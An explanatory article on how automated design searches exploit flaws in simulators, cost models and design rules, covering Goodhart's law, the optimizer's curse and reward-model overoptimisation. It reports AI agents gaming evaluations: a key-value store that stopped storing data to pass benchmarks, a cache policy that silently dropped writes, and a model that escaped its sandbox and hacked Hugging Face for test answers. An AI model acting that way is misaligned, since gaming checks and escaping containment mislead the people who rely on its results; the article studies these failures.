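# How automated search exploits simulators, cost models and design rules

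## What is being optimised, and what stands in for it

Engineering design largely consists of choosing among alternatives, such as which of many possible processors runs programs fastest for its price, or which arrangement of wires fits on the smallest chip. The *target* is what the designers want from the choice. They can seldom measure it while they are choosing, because the product does not exist yet, so they score each alternative on a *proxy*, a number or test that stands in for the target. Often a program does the choosing through an *automated search*, which proposes a design, gets its score, uses the score to decide what to propose next, and repeats this hundreds or millions of times without anyone looking at most of the candidates.

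Every proxy scores some designs wrongly. A person who tries six designs in good faith will probably never try one of these, but a search that tries thousands may well do so, and it will keep the design if the error raises its score.

### Choosing a processor's cache settings

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data close to the processor, which might otherwise wait 200 clock cycles or more for main memory. Processors have several levels of cache, from a small first level (L1) to a larger second (L2) and a still larger last level. For each level, a designer chooses a size, an associativity (the number of places where the cache may put a given piece of data), a prefetcher (a circuit that predicts what data the program will need and fetches it early) and a replacement policy (the rule for which data to remove when the cache is full).

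*AgentDSE* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used four search methods to look for processor designs. The goal of such work is a chip that runs its owners' programs quickly, but the searches maximised a narrower measure, the average number of instructions the processor completes per clock cycle on recorded stretches of three standard benchmark programs. This number came from ChampSim, a *simulator*, which is a program that imitates a system step by step and estimates how a design would behave. Each design also had to keep its cache memory within 4.5 mebibytes. This limit works as a *design rule*, a pass-or-fail condition that stands in for a requirement, here that the memory take up an affordable area of silicon. It is a rough stand-in, since two caches of equal capacity can differ in area. Chip factories have many rules like this, including a minimum spacing between wires, which stands in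 for manufacturability.

Random search, a genetic algorithm (which breeds new designs from the best so far) and Bayesian optimisation (which fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to pick the next design) each had 1,000 evaluations. An AI coding agent, which read the results and kept notes on them, stopped on its own after about 50. On one program, mcf, the agent's best design completed 0.614 instructions per cycle, against 0.612 for the genetic algorithm, 0.611 for Bayesian optimisation and 0.594 for random search. On the other two programs, all four methods finished within 2 per cent of each other. Wang and colleagues treat those results as ties because the simulator's run-to-run variation is at least that large. Each simulation covered five million instructions, which a real processor at these rates completes in a few milliseconds, so the searches were choosing a chip's memory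 system from a very short sample of its work.

A *cost model* would have been quicker still. This is a formula or a trained predictor that estimates a design's cost without running or simulating it. The textbook formula for a cache is

average access time = hit time + miss rate × miss penalty,

where a hit is a request that the cache can serve and a miss is one that has to go further out. It is useful and it can mislead. In its notes on mcf, the AI agent conjectured that an aggressive prefetcher would increase the number of misses and still speed the program up, because the useful prefetches hide the long wait for main memory. It tried the change and performance rose. In a separate run, removing the L2 prefetcher from a design cut it from 0.405 instructions per cycle to 0.329. A search that scored designs on misses alone could easily have thrown that prefetcher out.

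Engineers call a cost model a *surrogate* when they train it on examples of designs and their measured results. Wang and colleagues compare their agent with DOSA, a method that uses a surrogate to design accelerators (chips specialised for neural networks). DOSA trains its surrogate on 72,701 results from an evaluation program called Timeloop, takes 10,430 search steps on the surrogate for each layer of a network, and then runs Timeloop only seven times per layer to check the best candidates. Those seven runs are a *reference evaluation*, which is slower than the proxy and higher in *fidelity*, meaning how closely an evaluation reproduces the conditions that matter for the target. Wang and colleagues call them "ground-truth" runs, although Timeloop is also a modelling program and no chip is involved. An evaluation used as the reference in one study would often count as a proxy in another.

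### What an evaluation costs

Automated search uses proxies because the real measurement takes too long. *MicroEvo* (2026), a study of automated processor design, counts about 3.95 × 10¹³ possible processors from 22 basic settings. At one minute per simulation, trying them all would take about 75 million years. A thousand simulations would take about 17 hours and cover about one design in 40 billion. One minute is also optimistic, since *GenAI for Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that detailed simulation takes days or weeks per design in the slowest cases.

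*Tools as Architecture Environments* (2026), a chapter in the Harvard textbook Architecture 2.0, describes the usual levels of evaluation. Its ranges are illustrative, and a real project should substitute its own.

| Evaluation | Typical time | Designs a search can afford | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula or surrogate | Milliseconds to seconds | Thousands to millions | Plainly invalid or inferior designs |
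| Detailed simulation | Minutes to days | Tens to hundreds | Wrong configurations, unsupported states |
| Synthesis and physical design | Hours to weeks | A handful to tens | Failures of timing, power, area or design rules |
| Prototype or manufactured chip | Weeks to years | Very few | Poor behaviour or reliability in the field |

Synthesis turns a written description of a circuit into logic gates, and physical design then places the gates and routes the wires between them. Even within this process, some results are proxies for others. Architecture 2.0 points out that the timing estimate from synthesis cannot show that the wires will fit, and that a design that looked fine after synthesis can fail once the wires are routed.

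The practical answer is a funnel, with evaluations that need little compute for many candidates and more demanding ones for the survivors. In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Sankaralingam (2026) proposes one for inventing new processor designs that would take in 10,000 candidates a week. Language models would cut these to 500 by argument alone. A hundred would go on to an analytical model, 20 to a simulator written for the purpose and five to an established simulator, and one or two would move towards deployment. He estimates that a human team explores perhaps 50 to 100 structurally distinct designs in a whole product generation. He adds that going beyond simulation to synthesis is often unnecessary, since the research community broadly accepts detailed simulation as sufficient for conventional digital logic. He reports the custom fairly, but it grew up around dozens of designs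 that people had proposed, and it is much weaker evidence that simulation is sufficient for the one design that survives from 10,000.

### Where the term comes from

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Many authors call it *reward hacking*, because much of the early work concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

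*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made reward hacking one of its five research problems. It described objectives that a program can "game" with solutions that are literally valid but miss the designer's intent. Its running example was an imaginary cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. It also cited a case in real hardware, where a genetic algorithm meant to evolve a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up the emissions of a nearby computer. The paper argued that, from the agent's point of view, a bug in its reward is part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is a strategy like any other.

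"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists Goodhart's law as one cause of reward hacking. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure stops being a good measure once people start optimising it. For example, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may ordinarily track how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could simply pour it down the drain.

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats and score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise the score, on the assumption that this would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on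 average 20 per cent more than human players without needing to finish. This behaviour depended as much on the layout of the course as on the scoring. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their makers, observes that the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if there had been no lagoon or if the targets had been placed slightly differently.

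Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, gave the phrase its standard definition and gathered about 60 examples, some of them involving simulators. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues trace such cases to a false assumption in the setup, often one the designer was unaware of making, and warn that a stronger search can find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. They also acknowledge that unexpected solutions range from tricks to real discoveries, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised professional players in 2016. According to them, no objective method separates the two, so strangeness alone is not a reason to reject a design.

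### Requirements against intent, model against world

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to locate the fault in each case on those lists. The paper is about software, but its scheme applies to hardware with little change. Stakeholders have an intent, *I*, and the written requirements, *R*, capture part of it. The product will run in the real world, *W*, while the tests assume a model of that world, *M*. An evaluator, *E*, accepts or rejects each candidate by checking it against *R* under the conditions in *M*. The difference between *R* and *I* is the *requirement gap*, and the difference between *M* and *W* is the *model gap*.

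Their main example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent had to make one faster and achieved about six times the throughput while passing every correctness test. It did this by no longer storing the values. The benchmark generated its data in a predictable sequence, so the program kept only the starting number and recomputed each value on demand. Nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its users put in it, which is a requirement gap. The test data also followed a pattern that real data does not, which is a model gap. Fixing either gap would leave the other in place.

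The cache task has both gaps too. Its requirements are stated in instructions per cycle, but a chip's speed also depends on how many cycles it runs per second, and a large first-level cache can force a slower clock. Its model consists of ChampSim and short stretches of three programs. The task description also omits a convention that designers normally follow, which is to make each level of cache at least as large as the level before it. Of the nine best designs that the AI agent found across its runs, eight followed this convention and one did not. The exception may be a good design, but we can't tell from its score, because the score comes from the same model.

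Krentsel and colleagues define a *false acceptance* as a case in which the evaluator passes a candidate that would violate the stakeholders' intent under at least one real condition. They define reward hacking as a false acceptance produced by optimisation, in which the search selects the candidate *because* its score benefits from one of the two gaps. If a program contains a rare timing fault that the tests happen to miss, that is only a false acceptance. If an agent introduces the same fault by removing the program's locks to make it faster, and the tests pass because their workload never triggers the fault, that is reward hacking. The faulty program can be identical in both cases, but only in the second did the fault help it get selected.

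A formal proof can establish that a candidate meets *R* in every situation that *M* allows, which is far more than any set of tests can do. This closes a third gap, the *evaluation gap*, in which the evaluator passes something that breaks the written requirements under the modelled conditions. But the proof takes *R* and *M* as premises. If *R* doesn't require keeping users' data, a program that discards the data can satisfy *R*, and the proof will still be correct. If *M* leaves out a real-world condition, the proof doesn't cover cases where that condition occurs. Adding detail to *M* helps, but the larger model may still omit something that matters. Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for small, closed problems. For an 8-bit adder whose only purpose is to return the right sum, people can write down the whole intent and list every input, which closes the other two gaps. Those gaps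 reopen if the adder's speed or power consumption also matters.

Their definition of reward hacking excludes a search that exploits a hole in the test suite when the requirements and the model were both sound, because the fault lies in the evaluation gap. Krakovna and colleagues' broader definition does not exclude such cases. The broader definition is more useful for somebody deciding whether to build the winning design, since the reported gain is false wherever the fault lies.

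### Inaccuracy, exploitation and knowledge

Discussions of gaming often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a proxy is inaccurate, that a search has benefited from the inaccuracy, and that an agent knew it was exploiting the inaccuracy.

An inaccurate proxy may do no harm. A search is misled by the *proxy error*, the difference between a design's gain on the proxy and its gain on the target. If a simulator overstates every design's speed by 10 per cent, a design that is really 5 per cent faster than the old one still comes out 5 per cent faster, so the proxy error is zero and the ranking is right. The ranking can go wrong when the error differs from design to design. For example, if a simulator never checks whether written data survives, a cache that loses writes may show a gain of 8 per cent when its real gain is zero, and so rank above a correct design that shows its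 real gain of 5 per cent.

A search can benefit from such an error just by keeping the highest-scoring candidate. Even random search, which uses no knowledge of the simulator, would choose the cache that loses writes whenever it came across it. The effect comes from selection, and its size can be worked out with fairly simple arithmetic. Krentsel and colleagues state that reward hacking requires neither deception nor intent to evade the evaluation. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about agents that learned to play the dungeon game NetHack for its score. The agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters, without knowing that anyone objected.

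Saying that an optimiser knew it was exploiting a flaw is a further claim. It has become a practical question now that language models run searches, because a model can read the simulator's source code and write down what it plans to do. In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its sandbox, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face's production systems to get the test's reference solutions. Krentsel and colleagues cite a forensic analysis that described this as "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". They classify the episode as reward hacking, but their definition would apply even if the model had understood nothing. A reference evaluation can show whether a design's gain is real without establishing what the agent knew, which has to be judged from evidence such as its notes and actions.

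## Estimating how much of a gain is error

Engineers often use simulators for years knowing that they are wrong in places. An architect who knows that a simulator handles an unusual cache setting badly will avoid the setting or distrust the result, so the error never reaches a product. Nobody applies that caution to each candidate in an automated search. The resulting damage depends partly on the number of candidates, but more on the size of the largest errors.

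### Why the best score is usually too high

If a team scores several designs on a proxy whose errors average zero and picks the highest-scoring one, the winner's score will still be too high on average. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the winner with the design that is really best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best design's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (score minus true value) must be at least as large. The best design's error averages zero because that design wasn't picked for its score.

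With three designs of equal true value, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With ten, it is too high by 1.54. Equal designs are the worst case, because error alone determines which one wins. The excess shrinks as the true values move apart, though less quickly than "The Optimizer's Curse" (2006) reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) attributes the wrong figures to an error in their simulation. For three designs spaced one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed.

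The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choice itself may be sound even though it is a mistake to believe the number attached to it.

To estimate how much of a winner's gain is real, write

proxy gain = real gain + error

and suppose that real gains and errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations S and E. Proxy gains then have a standard deviation of √(S² + E²), and the best of n candidates shows on average

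shown gain = m(n) × √(S² + E²),

where m(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. The real part of the shown gain is

expected real gain = shown gain × S² / (S² + E²).

The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts real gain from proxy gain. This slope is the covariance of the two gains, S², divided by the variance of the proxy gain, S² + E². The covariance is S² because the proxy's error is uncorrelated with the real gain.

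If real gains have a standard deviation of 1 point (say, one percentage point of speed) and errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the real fraction of the reported gain is 1/5. The best of 10 candidates has a reported gain of about 3.4 points and a real gain of about 0.7. The best of 10,000 has a reported gain of about 8.6 points and a real gain of about 1.7. Four fifths of the reported gain is error in both cases, but the real gain still rises with the size of the search, so the larger search was worth running if the extra simulations took little time. The error becomes a problem when somebody approves a redesign because they expect 8.6 points.

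This calculation assumes that the average candidate is as good as the existing design, but random changes to a well-tuned design mostly make it worse. If the average candidate is 1 point worse than the existing design, and the proxy measures this correctly, every figure drops by 1 point. The best of 10 then shows a gain of 2.4 points but is actually 0.3 points worse than the existing design.

A better proxy can help more than a bigger search. Halving the errors to 1 point raises the fraction of the gain that is real to one half, and the best of 10 candidates then has a real gain of about 1.1 points. The original proxy would need nearly 100 candidates to reach the same real gain.

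Ranking by score works here only because every candidate's error has the same spread. A surrogate is usually more accurate on familiar designs than on strange ones. Suppose a strange design shows a gain of 5 points with an error of 2, and a familiar one shows 3 points with an error of 1. Their expected real gains are 1.0 and 1.5, so the familiar design is the better choice despite its lower score. Smith and Winkler recommended this Bayesian remedy, and pessimistic scoring, which marks uncertain candidates down further, is related to it. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities. In a design search, they can come from estimating E by running the reference evaluation on a sample of candidates, then using E and the spread of the proxy scores to calculate S.

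Candidates in a real search are seldom independent either. Smith and Winkler pointed out that errors shared between alternatives reduce the disappointment, since an error that inflates the scores of similar caches equally has little effect on which one is chosen. So 10,000 small variations on one design may behave like far fewer independent draws. The exception is an error so large that the search generates a whole family of designs that exploit it.

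### A loophole that one design in 10,000 triggers

If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, an error of 20 points practically never happens. But real evaluation programs have bugs, and a bug can easily cause an error that large.

Suppose that 1 candidate in 10,000 triggers a loophole in the simulator. The chance that at least one of n independent candidates does so is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. This is 0.2 per cent for 20 hand-made designs and about 86 per cent for 20,000 designs generated by a search. A team that simulates 20 designs a year could easily stop using the simulator before finding the loophole, while a search that runs 1,000 simulations a day reaches 20,000 in 20 days.

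The loophole also changes the conclusion about large searches. If the numbers in the worked example stay the same, but every design that triggers the loophole shows 20 points and is worth nothing, one such design is enough to beat all the candidates that don't trigger it.

| Candidates | Shown gain, best honest design | Its real gain | Chance of meeting the loophole | Average real gain of the design selected |
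|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.1% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 63% | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 9.8 | 2.0 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The average real gain peaks at around 1,000 candidates, and at 10,000 it is slightly lower than at 10. An ordinary accuracy check would almost certainly miss the loophole, because a random sample of 50 designs has only a 0.5 per cent chance of including one that triggers it. This is why it helps to compare finalists with random candidates.

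These figures assume that the search draws each candidate independently of earlier ones. As Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) observe in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, evolutionary search generates new candidates from those it selected in the previous generation, so they can inherit a loophole. If the ten best designs in a population of 100 each have ten offspring, and nine in ten offspring keep a parent's loophole, then one selected design with a loophole leaves about nine in the next generation. Those nine outscore everything else, so they take nine of the ten breeding places and leave about 81. Within two generations, most of the computing time goes to refining designs that work only in the simulator.

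Inheritance also makes complicated loopholes easier to reach. Say an exploit needs three separate changes, each of which turns up in 1 candidate in 100. Independent sampling would find all three together about once in a million tries. But if each change raises the score a little by itself, evolutionary search can collect them one at a time, in roughly 300 tries. A language model that runs the search may need even fewer. Krentsel and colleagues point out that the agent learns more about what the evaluation rewards from every failure, benchmark score and profiler report, while the evaluation itself stays fixed.

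Loopholes can also be easier to find than real improvements. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt, a bin and a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. An agent standing on dirt can cover it with a rug in one action, but cleaning it properly means picking it up, finding the bin and depositing it there. An agent trained on the sensor's count ended with a score of 23 out of a possible 24 and had put no dirt in the bin. This toy example has a single fixed layout and a loophole that Osei built in on purpose, but the asymmetry is common in engineering, because skipping work is usually a smaller edit to a program than doing the work faster.

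### When a larger search gives a worse design

The loophole is a crude version of a heavy tail. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so very large values are rare but not extremely rare.

If real gains have a standard deviation of 1 point, a candidate could show a gain of 10 points by having a real gain of at least 2 and an error of at least 8, or by having any above-average real gain and an error of at least 10. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the first case is about five times as likely as the second. If the probability of an error above x instead falls as 1/x³, the second case is about 11 times as likely as the first, and almost all the top-ranked candidates are ordinary designs with huge errors.

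Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general result for a search that accepts any candidate whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the real value, and the real value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected real value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates. If the errors have light enough tails and the real value has no upper limit, the expected real value grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds a worse case, in which the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the real value's. Score and real value are then negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher score there is evidence of a worse candidate.

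Whether a given proxy has heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are neural networks that learn from people's judgements to score a language model's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and roughly normal on text written by a language model. This is mildly reassuring about learned scores, but it is little evidence about simulators and timing code, which have an obvious source of heavy tails. Speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one, so a bug that makes the measured new time close to zero produces an almost unlimited apparent gain.

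A search can also lower the target without any random error if the proxy leaves out something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a world with limited resources and several valuable attributes, only some of which count towards the optimiser's score. They proved that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the optimiser could still reduce an omitted attribute to increase a counted one.

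Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best balance sets each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. Maximising a score that counts only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. Utility can rise at first, while some resources are unused, and then fall as the optimiser takes resources from the attributes the score omits. A processor search that counts instructions per cycle and ignores clock speed has the same structure.

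Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also stated a condition, compactness, under which optimising an incomplete score becomes arbitrarily harmful. Roughly, the condition is that nobody can keep moving in any direction without either running out of resources or losing utility. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this is the wrong condition because it guarantees harm only if the omitted attributes can fall far enough, and sometimes they can't. It also rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies plainly fail in such cases too.

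Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best state, though it may still improve on the present one. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present state. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

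In a small example of Neth's, the effect of optimising a proxy depends on whether it is measured against the starting point or the best possible state. Two non-negative features, x and y, are limited by resources to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. Fully optimising the proxy leads to about x = 4.25, y = 0, where utility is about 4.25. That is a slight improvement on a start at (2, 2), where utility is 4, but a loss of about 1.75 from a start at (3, 3). The best possible state has a utility of about 6.6, so using the proxy instead of the true measure loses about 2.4. By Neth's reckoning, measuring true utility is worthwhile whenever doing so uses up less utility than that.

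Actual Balance is useful because an engineer can often judge it without measuring anything. If the current design has a property that the score leaves out and that no amount of speed would make up for, such as keeping the data that users store, and the search can trade that property away, then a search run to its end will produce a worse design than the one it started from. Neth concedes that results of this kind hold only in the long run, so they can't be used to tell whether the damage begins after a hundred evaluations or a billion.

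Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a compatible conclusion about AI systems with a fixed objective in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe, highly capable optimisation is catastrophic, and limiting capability by the right amount produces good outcomes. This result provides a theoretical case for early stopping but doesn't specify the stopping point.

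### Measured curves

The best-known measurements come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens to the target as optimisation of a reward model continues. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, then optimised answers against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

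They tried two methods: picking the best of n answers, and reinforcement learning. To measure how far optimisation had gone they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised system gives the same distribution of answers as the original and grows as the two move apart. For the best of n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed

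best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, flatten and come down. For the best of n the peak is at d = α/2β, and the whole gain has gone by d = α/β. For reinforcement learning the peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. In these terms picking the best of n is a gentle method, since 1,000 candidates give a d of only 2.4 and 60,000 give 3.2. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and only then tested it up to 60,000, where it held.

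Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also stated the fraction S²/(S² + E²) from the worked example, and concluded that the gold score would never fall if independent normal error were the only problem. It did fall, and they attributed this mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

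Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. Later work has mostly extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

The most recent test measured how the peak depends on the amount of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidate answers for each of 128 prompts. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. This score rose linearly with √log M. For the smallest proxy, the fit explained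 99 per cent of the variation, though log M fit almost as well. The 500-fold increase in data raised √log M by 40 per cent.

Their theory treats the problem as a choice among normal draws, much like the worked example. The achievable gain is at most about σ√(2 × min(K, log pM)), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence the optimiser may use and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log pM, further optimisation has no more information to use. A surrogate for chip designs learns from measured values rather than comparisons, so the constants, and perhaps the exact law, won't carry over. The bound is still a good reason to doubt that more training data alone will support a much longer search.

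Good average accuracy doesn't show how much of a gain is real either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any amount of misspecification, however small, there is some proxy whose optimisation is catastrophic. The proof uses an artificial proxy, and the paper predicts that natural proxies that meet a strict accuracy condition will do much better. But an engineer can't tell from a small average error which kind of proxy they have.

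### Four types of failure

Goodhart's law covers all of these cases, so it is too general to help much in deciding what to do about any of them. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into four types that often occur together.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example in design search | Effect of more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | The best of 10,000 shows 8.6 points and has 1.7 | The real gain still rises, slowly |
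| Extremal | The search reaches designs for which the proxy no longer tracks the target | A surrogate scores designs unlike its training examples | The real gain can fall |
| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the target as the past correlation suggested | Removing a prefetcher to reduce cache misses slows the processor | The real gain can stall or fall |
| Adversarial | An agent with a goal of its own takes advantage of the measure | An AI agent breaks into another system to get a test's answers | Depends on what the agent can do |

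Regressional error is the only type that the formula above can correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, calls it the easiest type to beat, because Bayesian reasoning deals with it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the proxy may work well until it breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. No number of measurements in ordinary weather would reveal the fault. The rare loophole is also an extremal failure, as are many failures caused by omitted attributes, which may track the score across ordinary designs and diverge from it only under strong optimization.

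Causal failures can happen within the ordinary range. A change that reduces cache misses can slow a processor down, as in the prefetcher example, even if existing processors with fewer misses are mostly faster. In the extreme case, a candidate sets the measurement directly, as when a program overwrites its own timer.

The adversarial type needs a second party with its own goal, and an ordinary genetic algorithm isn't one. In 2022 Gao and colleagues left this type out of their analysis because their models were too weak for such strategies, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of them. The agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 shows that this capability now exists. Curves from weaker optimisers may therefore not reliably predict what such an agent will do to a test.

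### What protects human designers, and where it fails

Making few attempts protects human designers, and so does knowing things about the product that nobody wrote into the test. Krentsel and colleagues think an expert would probably have rejected the key-value store that never stored its values, whatever its benchmark score, because it is common sense that such a system must store values. People also mostly want the product to work, so an engineer who notices that a result depends on a simulator bug will normally report the bug.

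Although one person tries few designs, a research field can try enough to find a rare loophole in a simulator. If 50 groups each try 20 designs a year on the same simulator, they will try 10,000 in a decade. If each design has a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting the loophole, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. Authors and journals prefer the best results, so they select designs much as an automated search does.

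People can use common sense to catch a faulty design only if they look at it. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to specify that a store must store data. They would have recognised the fault on sight, but an automated search depends on what people foresee. Common sense is also better at catching absurdities than small errors. People are likely to question a sixfold speed-up from a program that stores nothing, while a 3 per cent gain from a slightly wrong memory delay looks like good engineering.

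People are less likely to act in good faith when their careers depend on the number being measured. Manheim and Garrabrant mention teachers who drill pupils in test technique or alter the grades, and Neth imagines a university department that counts publications and so publishes many variations on the same paper. But people can also mislead themselves in good faith. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples. An honest engineer who spends years keeping only the changes that help on the same few benchmark programs is overfitting to those programs.

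## Checking a simulator before a search runs on it

A random sample of designs will almost certainly miss a rare loophole, so the people running a search have to look for one on purpose. They can start by listing what the simulator leaves out, which impossible designs it fails to reject, and which of its internal checks are missing from the fast version that the search will use. For each item on the list, they write a deliberately bad design and see how it scores. If it scores well, they have found a loophole with a single simulation.

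### The writes that disappeared

*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that invents cache replacement policies. The usual baseline policy, LRU (least recently used), removes the block that has gone unused longest to make room for new data. Researchers have spent decades improving on it, partly through championships in which every entry runs on the same simulator. Gupta and colleagues broadly followed the rules of the 2017 championship, which used the ChampSim simulator. The policy to beat was Mockingjay, published in 2022, which predicts when the program will next need each block and removes the one with the latest predicted use.

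ArchAgent connects ChampSim to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models improve a program over many generations. In each cycle, AlphaEvolve builds a prompt from the code of earlier policies in a database, the task, notes on the simulator and ideas from the research literature. The prompt also includes instructions to produce designs that real hardware could implement, within limits on storage and code length. Google's Gemini 2.5 models then write a new policy in C++. The system compiles this policy into ChampSim, simulates it on recorded stretches of 19 memory-intensive benchmarks from the SPEC 2006 suite, and scores it by its instructions per cycle relative to LRU. It then adds the policy and its score to the database for the next cycle.

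Speed was the main obstacle, because a championship run covers a billion instructions of each program and can take more than 12 hours. Gupta and colleagues therefore searched with runs of up to 100 million instructions, which finished within an hour, and used the full billion only to validate the results. They also compiled ChampSim with compiler optimisations switched on, which makes the simulator run faster.

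In an early experiment the search produced Policy12, which seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3 per cent with prefetching off and 4 per cent with it on. The gain came from how the policy treated writes. When a processor changes a piece of data, the new value must eventually pass through the caches to main memory. A replacement policy can sometimes decline to store an incoming block, which is called bypassing. Bypassing is harmless for a read, because the processor still gets the value and main memory keeps its copy. A write that bypasses the cache must continue to main memory, or the new value is lost. ChampSim does not support write bypassing in the last-level cache, so a policy must not use it there.

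Only an assertion enforced that rule, which is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false. Programmers use assertions to catch mistakes during development, and optimised builds commonly leave them out. ChampSim's optimised build left this one out, so nothing stopped Policy12 from bypassing writes, which then vanished from the simulated system. This raised the score because the cache no longer had to remove a possibly useful block to make room for the write, and main memory had fewer writes to handle. A real chip that did this would give programs out-of-date values.

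ChampSim could not detect the loss because it is *trace-driven*. A trace is a recording of the instructions that a program executed and the memory addresses it used. The simulator replays the recording and calculates how long each step would take, but it holds no data values and computes no results. If the program later reads an address whose write was lost, the simulator adds the usual delay and continues. The lost value cannot make the program crash or print a wrong answer, because the recording already fixes everything the program does.

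A simulator that executes the program itself could have caught the fault, but only if the program's data passed through the simulated cache. Simulators that compute the data in one part and the timing in another would also have missed it.

Gupta and colleagues call the episode a "simulator escape" and contrast it with the behaviour of a researcher acting in good faith. Another difference is that ArchAgent's search ran in the build without the assertion. Someone writing a bypassing policy by hand would probably test it first in a debug build, where the assertion would stop the program and point to the mistake.

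### What the search gained honestly

The search started from Mockingjay's code and produced Policy31 in 18 days. Policy31 ran 12.2 per cent faster than LRU without prefetching and 8.0 per cent faster with it, compared with 11.4 and 7.0 per cent for Mockingjay. Policy31 was therefore about 0.7 and 0.9 per cent faster than Mockingjay, less than a quarter of the gain Policy12 had appeared to make. Ranking the two policies by score would have put Policy12 first, even though it lost data.

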